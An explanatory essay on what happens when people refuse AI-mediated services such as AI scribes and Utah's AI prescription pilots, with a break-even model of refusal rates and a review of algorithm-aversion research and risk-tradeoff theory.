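# When people refuse AI-mediated services and turn to worse unregulated alternatives

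## What refusing an AI-mediated service means, and where refusers can go

In an AI-mediated service, an AI system advises, screens, talks to or makes decisions about people, with or without a human also involved. Clinics, benefits offices, lenders and shops increasingly work this way, and some people refuse by opting out of the AI part, leaving, or never coming at all. Regulators and companies mostly judge an AI system by what happens to the people who use it. That leaves out anyone who refused it and went to an untrained healer, an unlicensed lender or a website that ignores the law. If enough people do that and fare badly enough, a service that became safer for its users can leave the whole population less safe.

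Most refusals are much smaller. *Why you should refuse to let your doctor record you* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) describes a visit by Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, to her physical therapist. The office was trying out an AI "scribe" for two weeks. The software records the appointment and drafts the note for the patient's chart. The therapist asked before switching it on, and Bender declined. The therapist had half expected this and wanted to know why.

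Refusing an AI note-taker need not change much. A clinician whose patient declines will probably go back to typing, according to KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?*. In computer etiquette's *opting out of ai note-taker tools in a medical context* (2026), an anonymous blogger describes refusing one in an online appointment. The provider said that nobody had refused before, took a minute to work out another way of keeping notes, and carried on.

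Suppose Bender's clinic had made recording a condition of treatment. She could have given in, looked for another licensed therapist, gone without treatment, or paid cash to someone who treats bad backs without oversight from a licensing board.

### The four links

For refusal to do harm on a scale that matters, four things have to happen in a row:

1. AI enters a service.
2. Some of the people who would have used the service refuse the AI part.
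3. Each refuser goes somewhere, even if that somewhere is home.
4. The place they reach is less safe for them than what they left.

In the blogger's case the fourth link failed, because the refuser ended up with the same provider, who took notes another way, and that was hardly more dangerous. When all four links hold, the damage depends on how many people refuse and how much worse they fare. The break-even refusal rate is the share of people refusing at which the harm to them cancels the gain to everyone who stays.

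"What they left" can mean the AI-mediated service on offer or the human service that existed before it. Comparing the refuser's alternative with the AI-mediated service shows whether that person chose badly, while comparing it with the earlier human service shows whether the arrival of AI hurt them. Suppose a clinic replaces its nurse with a chatbot, and a patient then buys antibiotics from a market stall. If she used to see the nurse, the change displaced her. If she always bought from the stall, it did not, though a careless count of stall customers would include her as displaced.

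### Services where AI already does the work

Utah's legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, which can suspend particular rules for a company during a trial. One trial lets Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The AI verifies the medication, screens for new side effects and drug interactions, confirms allergies, and renews for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

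The trial has three phases. In the first, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the physician checks renewals afterward, and in the third, the physician checks only a random sample. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the trial to be suspended immediately. The state declined because a physician was still reviewing every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

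In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, announced a trial that goes further by having its AI issue first prescriptions, for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult verifies their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription, at prices from $4.99 a month. Two physicians must separately approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews each case afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a 10% monthly sample plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

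Far more people meet automation on the telephone. About 74 million Americans receive Social Security, the federal retirement and disability benefit, and the agency that pays it uses an automated system on its national phone line. Social Security Administration (2026) reports that the system handled nearly 40% of calls in June. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 40% for the whole fiscal year and an average wait of 5.6 minutes, down from 28 minutes two years earlier. If those waiting times are right, the system has also helped callers who never wanted to talk to it, by shortening the queue.

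### Being in a position to refuse

John McGing, a former Social Security employee in Maryland, called the agency in 2025 on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later demand back. In KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, he describes a bot that answered every version of his question with stock replies to other questions. Pressing keys did nothing, and he reached a person only when the system glitched. His call came close to forced automation, which means offering a service only through a machine. A caller in that position cannot refuse the AI without losing the service.

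Scribes are near the other end. Under an opt-out, the provider uses AI unless the person says no. A clinician who asks first and waits for a yes is, strictly, using an opt-in. The distinction is less clear in practice. Spoken consent is common, and legal requirements differ from state to state. The blogger's provider had also built a working routine around the tool, so a refusal meant the provider had to stop and improvise.

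None of this helps people who do not know that AI is being used. Disclosure means telling them that it is used, and how. A Utah law (Utah Legislature, 2025) requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and not human before a user gets access, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. In ordinary medical care, patients often do not know whether AI is used. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 16% said that a provider had used AI in their care, 46% were not sure, and 53% felt that they had little or no say in the matter. This uncertainty can lead some patients to accept AI that they would have refused, and others to avoid a clinic over AI that it does not use.

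People who do know, and who refuse, may simply prefer humans. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. A driver shows it by following a friend's guess over a route planner that has been right all month. Preferring a human who performs better is not algorithm aversion. Researchers at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, surveyed 924 mammogram patients and found that 71.5% supported using AI to help read the scans, but only 6.6% supported AI as the sole reader. Nearly 60% would rather wait hours or days for a radiologist than get an AI result immediately. Whether those patients are algorithm averse depends on how well AI reads mammograms alone, which a patient survey can't establish.

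### Where refusers go

The safest option for people who refuse an AI service is usually to get the same regulated service from a person. Both Utah trials offer something like this. Doctronic's patients can ask at any time for a physician to review their case and decide in place of the AI. Nolla's patients can message a licensed physician through the app at no extra cost, but it is less clear whether that physician will prescribe for somebody who refuses the face scan. Some governments are starting to require a human option, and California customers will have a right to a human service agent from January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

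People who refuse can also go to another regulated provider. A person with acne who refuses Nolla can see a dermatologist, who holds a licence and can lose it. But Nolla's selling point is that dermatologists are slow and expensive to reach. If so, this option is open mainly to people with money and time, and poorer patients give up more by refusing. Switching also requires a competitor. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll in which more than half of 1,001 US adults said they would give an automated system three minutes before walking away. The poll concerned brand loyalty, and Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents, commissioned it. Unlike a shop's customer, McGing could not switch to a competitor, because there is only one Social Security Administration.

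Some refusers get no service at all, which is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. Utah has a third trial, for renewing mental health prescriptions, which the Utah Department of Commerce justifies by saying that most of the state's counties have too few mental health providers and up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care. A patient there who declines an AI renewal and cannot find a psychiatrist may run out of medication. The shortage is an argument for the AI, since for many residents the realistic alternative is no care, but it is also why refusing could be so harmful.

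That leaves the unregulated alternative, a provider that nobody licenses or inspects and that customers cannot hold responsible for mistakes. Examples are a website that posts prescription acne drugs to anyone with a bank card, a neighbour who lends at ruinous weekly interest, and a healer with no training. Some unregulated providers do no harm. A financial adviser told KFF Health News about a client whose bank changed its routing number. Social Security flagged the client's account for fraud and stopped paying her, and she borrowed from her family until she could travel half an hour to an office and prove who she was. She had not refused any service, and her family treated her kindly. Someone with the same gap in income but no family to borrow from would have had to look elsewhere.

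### Mistaken and reasonable refusals

A refusal is a mistake when the AI would have served that person better than what they chose. Yeun Joon Kim, who studies organisational behaviour at Cambridge Judge Business School, suggests one reason people make this mistake is that they tend to think of their own illness as unique, and so doubt that a machine could recognise it. Kim adds that researchers do not properly understand this bias.

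Distrust can also make an AI worse for the person who distrusts it. In an experiment by Reis, Kim and colleagues, summarised by Cambridge Judge Business School, participants described symptoms for a fictional medical case. Those who believed they were writing to an AI gave poorer descriptions than those who believed they were writing to a doctor. The effect was moderate, but it means that an AI that matches doctors on complete case descriptions may do worse than they do for patients who tell it less.

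Other refusals are reasonable because the AI may make more errors for people like the refuser, even if its average score is good. Bender and Muldowney point out that speech software works less well for people with speech disorders or non-standard accents, and when an AI scribe gets a patient's words wrong, the error goes into the chart. Language models may also play down the symptoms of certain demographic groups when they write case notes, according to a second paper by Choi, Kim and colleagues that the Cambridge school describes.

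Data use is another ground for refusal. KFF Health News reports that a scribe company may use appointment data to improve its software without telling the patient, once it has removed identifying details. Terms vary a good deal by service. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, bars the company from selling, leasing or licensing user data and allows it to share the data only with listed recipients such as pharmacies, hosting firms and auditors.

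The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any error in it. Who is responsible for Doctronic's errors is unsettled because the courts have not yet had to decide, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Nolla's contract with the state bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. A patient who refuses an AI prescriber for fear of having no redress may therefore have a stronger case against one company than another, and would need to read the contracts to find out.

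People also refuse AI services for reasons other than accuracy, privacy and redress. In *I Felt Violated* (Thompson, 2026), an obstetrician recounts a complaint from a patient who felt violated by the presence of an AI scribe during an examination. A flawless transcript would not have resolved that objection. Bender and Muldowney's argument is partly collective. They say that if most patients refuse scribes, clinics will find it harder to claim efficiency gains and to give each clinician more appointments. By contrast, Eric Boose, a family doctor at the Cleveland Clinic, says that the tool lets him sit and listen instead of typing.

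Often nobody can yet tell which sort of refusal a case is. About three months into the Doctronic trial, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and some weaknesses that outside testers had found by attacking the system. It reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases, so a patient who refused at that point was not ignoring proof that the AI was better.

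Whether a refusal is reasonable also doesn't determine whether it ends well. Someone with good reason to distrust a lender's automated credit check can still end up in debt to a loan shark, while someone who refuses an AI scribe out of prejudice loses nothing if the doctor types a good note.

### What researchers have observed

Most studies observe one step in the process of refusing an AI-mediated service and turning to an alternative. Laboratory experiments isolate the act of refusing by giving volunteers a choice between a human and an algorithm, but the volunteers have no real service, such as a clinic, to leave. Other experiments add a human option, or tell some participants that AI is involved, and measure how acceptance changes. Surveys like the one of mammogram patients record what people say they would do.

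Live services mostly record the behaviour of people who stay. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a Doctronic executive calls repeat use of its renewal tool "off the charts", but repeat use covers only patients who had already accepted the AI once. Finding out where the others go takes a natural experiment, in which a service changes for some people but not for comparable others, so that researchers can see where the affected group turns up. Case histories of imposed automation show the whole sequence from refusal onward for particular people, but not how common it is. Separate research examines the harm people suffer from untrained healers and illegal lenders, though most of it concerns customers who went to them for reasons unrelated to AI.

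## How refusal can cancel a safety gain

Suppose a chain of clinics treats 10,000 people a year, and its nurses make mistakes that seriously harm 50 of them. The chain replaces the nurses with a chatbot that would seriously harm only 40. (All the clinic numbers in this section are invented.) Let G be the fall in harm per patient who stays, which here is 10 per 10,000. A share r of the patients refuse the chatbot and go elsewhere, and L is the average rise in harm per refuser.

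Total harm falls only if the gains of the people who stay outweigh the losses of the people who refuse:

(1 − r)G > rL

Adding rG to both sides gives G > r(G + L), so harm falls as long as r is below the break-even refusal rate, G/(G + L).

Both G and L take the old human service as their starting point, so people who never used it count towards neither.

L depends on where people go. Here is what happens if all the refusers end up in the same place:

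| Where refusers go | Serious harms per 10,000 people there | L per 10,000 | Break-even refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same nurses as before | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| No care | 90 | 40 | 20% |
| An untrained healer | 240 | 190 | 5% |

If the clinics keep nurses available to anyone who asks, refusal reduces the safety gain but can't reverse it. Even if nine in ten patients refuse, there is still one fewer serious harm than before. But if refusers go to an untrained healer instead, each one cancels the gains of 19 people who stayed.

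Real refusers would make different choices. Suppose 70% see a nurse at the same clinic, 10% find another licensed clinic that is just as safe, 15% go without care and 5% go to the healer. Weighting the rise in harm for each option by the share of refusers who choose it gives an L of 15.5 and a break-even rate of 39%. The 5% who go to the healer account for more than half of L. If the clinic stops offering a nurse, and the patients who would have seen one split among the other three options in the same proportions as the other refusers, L rises to about 52 and the break-even rate drops to 16%.

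The formula treats L as fixed, which it may not be. If the first people to refuse are those who can afford another clinic, L starts low and rises as poorer patients also refuse. The formula also requires measuring all harms on one scale, which is awkward when the gain is fewer missed infections and the loss is debt.

### A real break-even rate

Researchers have done this calculation for an airline safety rule. In the United States, a child under two may fly on a parent's lap. Requiring a restraint seat would protect infants in some crashes, but parents would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling*, estimated that the seats would prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year, among 6.5 million boardings by children under two. They also estimated that if more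 than 5.4% of families switched to driving, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented. In terms of the formula, each family that switched would take on roughly 18 times as much risk as each family that kept flying would avoid.

The 5.4% threshold assumes that each avoided boarding adds 300 miles of driving and that parents with infants have 0.3 times the average driver's risk of a fatal crash. If each avoided boarding adds 200 miles instead, the threshold rises to about 13%. If the parents' risk is the same as the average driver's, the threshold falls to about 1%.

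The Federal Aviation Administration's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) reached the same conclusion by a wider margin. The agency assumed that a third of families would switch on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5% on trips of 1,000 miles or more. Overall, about 14% would switch, causing 72 extra deaths over ten years, while the seats would save about one infant. Those figures imply a break-even rate of only about 0.2%, partly because the agency expected the seats to save fewer infants than Newman and colleagues did, who expected four a decade.

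Nobody had observed families making the choice, so the agency estimated its diversion rates from the share of travellers who already drive each distance and from studies of how air passengers respond to price. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had rejected the agency's earlier diversion estimates as too high, and the American Academy of Pediatrics said that no data supported the worry. Anyone applying the formula to AI has the same problem. A trial can measure G, as it can for AI-read mammograms, but estimating r and L requires finding out what people did after refusing.

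The regulator of the safer service may have little reason to find out what happens to people who refuse it. UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths it prevents* (2003) quotes David Bishai of Johns Hopkins, who wrote an editorial accompanying the child-seat study, as saying that the infant killed in a car "will not haunt anybody in the world of aviation safety."

### People whom AI draws in

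So far the sum includes only people who used the old service. A chatbot that costs a few dollars and answers at midnight will also attract people who used no service before, and their gains can offset the refusers' losses.

Let n be the number of newcomers for each original user, and B the average fall in harm for a newcomer. Total harm then falls if (1 − r)G + nB > rL, and the break-even rate becomes (G + nB)/(G + L). In the clinic example, people who had no care faced 90 serious harms per 10,000 and now face 40, so B is 50. If 1,000 such people join the original 10,000 and all the refusers go to the healer, the break-even rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. Four of these newcomers offset one refuser who goes to the healer, since that refuser adds 190 per 10,000 to the expected harm and gives up a gain of 10. One newcomer who used to see the healer is enough to offset one such refuser.

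In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, the law professors Rascoff and Revesz argue that when American courts and agencies study the side effects of safety rules, analysts look for harmful ones and ignore helpful ones, which biases the results against regulation. For example, a tighter limit on carbon monoxide from cars was meant to clean the air, but it also cut deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. Critics of a new technology could easily make the same mistake by counting the patients who leave a chatbot but not those who see a clinician of any sort for the first time.

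B isn't always positive, though. Someone whose cold would have cleared up in a week may be worse off with an app that prescribes.

### One group's loss

Suppose 1,000 of the clinics' 10,000 patients belong to a community that has had bad experiences with official computer systems. Among the other 9,000 patients, 2% refuse and go without care. Among the 1,000 in the community, 30% refuse and go to an untrained healer.

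Overall, 4.8% of people refuse, which is below the break-even rate of about 7%, so serious harms fall from 50 to about 47 and the chatbot passes. But within the community, serious harms rise from 5 to 10.

To catch this, the evaluator has to repeat the calculation for the group alone, using its own refusal rate, L and G. The community's break-even rate is 5%, but 30% of its members refused. Using the group's own G matters because an AI may make more errors for that group, as speech software does for people with non-standard accents. If G is zero or negative for the group, there was no safety gain for refusal to cancel. Only newcomers from the same community should count in the group's calculation, because a new patient from elsewhere doesn't help a family that went to the healer.

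Car airbags raised this problem in the 1990s. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites the US government's count that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. This clear net gain did not address the concerns of parents of small children. Wiener describes the eventual aim as a "smart" airbag that would save more adults and kill fewer children.

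If the chatbot fails the group test, the clinics may not need to drop it as long as they keep a nurse in that community.

### Why a safer clinic may not mean a safer town

Several older ideas from economics, law and psychology help to explain what makes G, r and L large or small. The one that bears on the whole inequality is the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They showed that when one of the conditions for the best possible outcome can't be met, it is in general wrong to meet all the others anyway. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares this to having no chocolate for a chocolate cake, when it is better to buy a cake or bake something else than to follow the rest of the recipe.

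Lancaster's illustration had a competitive industry, a monopoly that nobody could change, and a monopoly that the government regulated. In an economy with no other distortions, the government should make the regulated firm charge what it costs to produce one more unit. When the other monopoly is present, the government should generally let the regulated firm charge more.

In the clinic example, the condition that can't be met is a town with no untrained healers. Because the town has them, the most accurate chatbot may not be the best choice. If G is 10, and 6% of patients refuse the chatbot and all go to the healer, total harm rises by 2 per 10,000. Suppose a version with a nurse on call has a G of only 6, because the nurse sometimes overrules correct advice, but only 1% of patients refuse it. Total harm then falls by about 4 per 10,000.

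The theorem doesn't determine which version to pick. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, stresses that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with the context, so the numbers needed to choose must come from elsewhere. The theorem also fits imperfectly because, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes, it deals with things that vary smoothly, like taxes, whereas a clinic either has a nurse on Tuesday or doesn't. Wiens, in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the mathematics extends well beyond economics, but each new use needs its own argument.

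L is similar to what John Graham and Jonathan Wiener called a countervailing risk in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), meaning a danger created by a measure that is meant to reduce another danger, the target risk. They sorted countervailing risks by whether the harm is of the same kind and whether it falls on the same people. With AI services, the people who stay get the benefit and the people who refuse bear the harm. If a misdiagnosis at the clinic becomes a misdiagnosis at the healer's, Graham and Wiener would call it a risk transfer. If a wrongly rejected loan application becomes a beating from a debt collector, the harm has also changed in kind, and they would call it a risk transformation.

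Wiener advises making the risk removed exceed the risk added by as much as possible, which means maximising (1 − r)G − rL. He rejects both ignoring side effects and refusing to tolerate any, and he warns against overstating them. Workers who strip asbestos out of buildings face dangers, but they would have faced some danger in another job, so only the difference counts. L is also a difference, because the nurses' care already carried a risk of 50 per 10,000. A refuser's total risk at the healer's is 240 per 10,000, so L is 190.

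Wiener blames the neglect of countervailing risks largely on divided responsibility, as when one agency oversees clinics and nobody oversees market stalls. But his framework assumes that somebody acted to reduce a risk, while organisations often adopt AI to save money or shorten a queue. If the AI is as safe as the nurses, G and the break-even rate are both zero, so any harm from refusal makes the population less safe unless benefits to newcomers offset it.

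### Why people leave, and why they might complain instead

A population's refusal rate can change. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that they are often motivated to regain a freedom that is threatened or removed. *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* (2026), a handbook chapter on the theory, gives these as its two founding assumptions. Brehm called the motivation reactance. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*, it is stronger when the freedom matters more and when the threat is greater, and the forbidden option becomes more attractive. Thomas Hammock and Brehm tested this by having an adult interfere when children expected to choose between candy bars.

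Forced automation therefore raises L by closing the human route, which was the safest alternative for refusers, and may also raise r through reactance. Reactance could affect where refusers go as well. Someone upset that they can no longer talk to a person may prefer an untrained healer to a better app because the healer is human. This is a guess, since reactance theory concerns the urge to recover a freedom and doesn't predict which substitute people will accept. The theory also applies only to people who thought they had a choice, so it wouldn't cover someone who had no doctor before the chatbot arrived.

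People unhappy with a service can leave, or they can complain in the hope of improving it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly as its customers moved to trucks. The customers who would have complained most effectively were among the first to leave, and the railway could operate without their money.

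In the model, exit counts towards r, while voice can lower r later by changing the service. If a hundred patients ask a clinic for the nurse, it may bring her back. If they go to the healer without complaining, the clinic may conclude that everybody likes the chatbot, because the only patients it can still survey are those who do.

Hirschman's account is weakest on the cost of leaving. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that he had generally treated exit as costless unless the customer felt some loyalty, and voice as expensive. That is reasonable for a shopper changing brands, but when a patient leaves a clinic for an untrained healer, the cost of exit is the whole of L, and she may not know how large it is.

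### Whether the people who stay keep their gain

G may also be smaller than tests of the AI suggest, because people change their behaviour when they feel safer. In the 1960s the US government made seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and several other features compulsory in new cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate," in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He argued that drivers have a demand for risk. A car that protects them makes fast driving less dangerous for them, so they drive faster, and some of the deaths shift from people inside cars to people outside them.

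Later studies cast doubt on the strong version of this claim. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains appeared much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. However, according to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most empirical tests have found at least some, though they relied on aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers behaved. It seems reasonable to expect that offsetting usually reduces a safety gain without eliminating it.

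An AI that checks for drug interactions at every renewal might have a similar effect. Patients might stop mentioning new pills to their pharmacist, and pharmacists might stop asking. If the chatbot's G is 10 in testing but 7 once people become less careful, the break-even rate with an untrained healer falls from 5% to about 3.6%.

Peltzman's drivers stayed in the regulated cars and drove them differently, so his work is not evidence that people will leave. Even if he had been entirely right about the roads, his findings would bear on G, not r.

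### Why bad providers survive

Normally a provider who harms customers loses them, which ought to bring L down over time. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni explained why this can fail. Buyers can inspect clothes before paying and judge a wine after drinking it, but they can't judge the quality of some services even afterwards. Darby and Karni called these credence goods, because the customer has to take them on trust.

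Medicine and car repair are the usual examples of services whose customers often can't tell whether they were served well. As Emons (1997) points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a driver whose mechanic replaced perfectly good brake shoes still has working brakes. A patient who lost a healthy appendix may also feel fine. Bad treatment by an untrained healer is even harder to detect, because many illnesses get better on their own and the healer gets the credit.

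Customers may keep using a provider they know is bad. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) presents a standard model in which a customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and solving it is worth 10. The seller can supply a cheap treatment, which fixes only the small problem, or an expensive one, which fixes both. If nobody can check the treatment or hold the seller liable, a self-interested seller always supplies the cheap one, and competition pushes the price down to 3. The treatment works half the time, so a visit is worth 5 minus 3, or 2 on average, while staying away is worth 1.6. The customer therefore visits, even though the seller is certain to cheat if the problem is big.

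Erlei also ran the market with real people as customers. When sellers weren't liable for bad results, people were generally less willing to approach an AI seller than a human one. If that carries over to clinics, making companies liable for their AI's mistakes could lower r. But people who left Erlei's market received a guaranteed payment, whereas people who leave a clinic may end up with a worse seller.

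Patients also can't easily tell whether a licensed chatbot is better than the nurse. Because they have trouble judging quality, they may refuse the chatbot and go to the healer without recognizing that his care is worse. The idea of credence goods explains less about illegal lending, where borrowers often know exactly how bad the terms are and take the loan because nobody else will lend to them.

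## Laboratory experiments on preferring humans to algorithms

Psychologists were asking whether people refuse good advice from machines long before chatbots existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas did better than human judges. When researchers showed such results to experts in the fields concerned, the experts doubted them. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes how stories like this became received wisdom. Scholars wrote for decades that people distrust algorithms, but hardly anyone ran an experiment to check.

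### Seeing the model make a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported the five experiments from the Wharton School in Pennsylvania that gave algorithm aversion its name. In the first, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer. They read a short profile of a real past applicant, with items such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well that person had done compared with classmates. A statistical model also made predictions from the same information.

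The researchers split the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the student's actual result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third saw both sets, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual result.

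The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.0 among those who had no practice. Seeing their own errors, which were often larger than the model's, did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

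Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and the human perform, and 610 of them saw the model outperform the human. Even those 610 tended to choose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was clear in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. The pattern also held when the human was another participant, and when the task was ranking American states by their number of departing air passengers, where the human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error.

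Unrealistic expectations of algorithms may partly explain this preference. In the larger of the two airline experiments, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They also overrated themselves, expecting to get about 17 right when people got two, but they seem to have forgiven their own errors more easily.

If patients also turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, the refusal rate depends on whether they notice the mistakes. They usually can't, because medicine is a credence good, meaning that patients often can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Dietvorst and colleagues expected less aversion where the algorithm or its errors are hidden. A chatbot could therefore keep nearly all its patients for a year, then lose many of them in the week a newspaper reports a death. A refusal rate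 measured soon after launch may underestimate later refusal.

### Letting people change the answer

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would choose a model more often if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict 20 high school students' percentile scores on a maths test, and told them that the available model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could completely overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

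The next experiment, with 816 people recruited online, allowed smaller adjustments to the model's forecasts. When people could not adjust the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Those allowed to move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5 on average. The groups with some control forecast more accurately than the group with none, because more of them used the model.

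The third experiment, with 818 people, addressed the earlier finding that people abandoned a model after seeing it err. Participants made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model, and were more likely to stay with an algorithm.

Letting people change a model's forecasts can also make the forecasts less accurate. An earlier manuscript of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues includes an airline experiment with 1,040 people. When people could overrule ten of 20 forecasts, the share choosing the model rose from 47% to 77%, but the group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of the group with no control, partly because some people made large, mistaken changes. About as many people chose the model when they could adjust every forecast by up to five ranks,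 and their changes reduced accuracy less. In the clinic example, this kind of control would lower both r and G, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much each falls.

It isn't obvious what the equivalent of a two-percentile adjustment would be for a patient, but choosing between two equally suitable drugs or correcting the app's summary of their symptoms might count. Participants in these experiments had at most a few dollars at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to patients, though the reason for it might. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but did not much mind how little they had, which is consistent with reactance theory.

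### Preferring the algorithm

Logg and colleagues made a different comparison and found the opposite of aversion, with people relying more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. The study measured reliance as weight on advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 153 has a weight on advice of 0.5.

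In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm weighted it at 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from people. The weightings were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of where songs would place in the charts, and 0.38 and 0.26 even for predictions of how attractive a stranger would find a possible date.

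The researchers then asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision making, to predict the result on dating. The academics expected people to give human advice more weight, by 0.14, but people had given the algorithm's advice more weight, by about 0.11.

When people had to pick an adviser, 75% preferred the algorithm to another participant. In a further experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Logg and colleagues report that 88% chose the algorithm over a fellow participant, but only 66% chose it over their own estimate. Some of what earlier researchers called distrust of algorithms was probably trust in one's own judgment. This may affect where people turn when they refuse an AI-mediated service, since one alternative is self-treatment at home.

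The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg's experiments didn't see the algorithm's record. In the Wharton experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform leaned towards it or were about evenly split. So people seem fairly willing to take an algorithm's advice at first, and less willing after they see it make mistakes.

This preference for algorithmic advice is weaker evidence about clinics, where patients compare a chatbot with a nurse, because Logg's participants compared an algorithm with other amateurs, such as 275 strangers guessing at the pop charts. Logg and colleagues left out expert advisers on purpose. Nobody can say exactly how much weight one expert's opinion deserves, and including experts would have made the labels differ in quality as well as in source.

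In one experiment, seventy professionals in American national security and 301 members of the public made forecasts on matters including Brexit and cyber sanctions. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Members of the public who got the algorithm's advice forecast more accurately than professionals who got the same advice. In an AI-mediated service where a clinician receives the AI's advice, this sort of resistance wouldn't show up in the refusal rate, because a doctor who ignores a correct warning about two drugs lowers G while every patient stays.

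### Tasks that seem to need a person

People's preference for humans over algorithms also depends on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises four online experiments and two field studies, the latter with over 56,000 people. One field study used Facebook advertisements for dating advice and financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human's advertisement and 1.6% on the algorithm's, which is practically no difference. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human's and 0.5% on the algorithm's.

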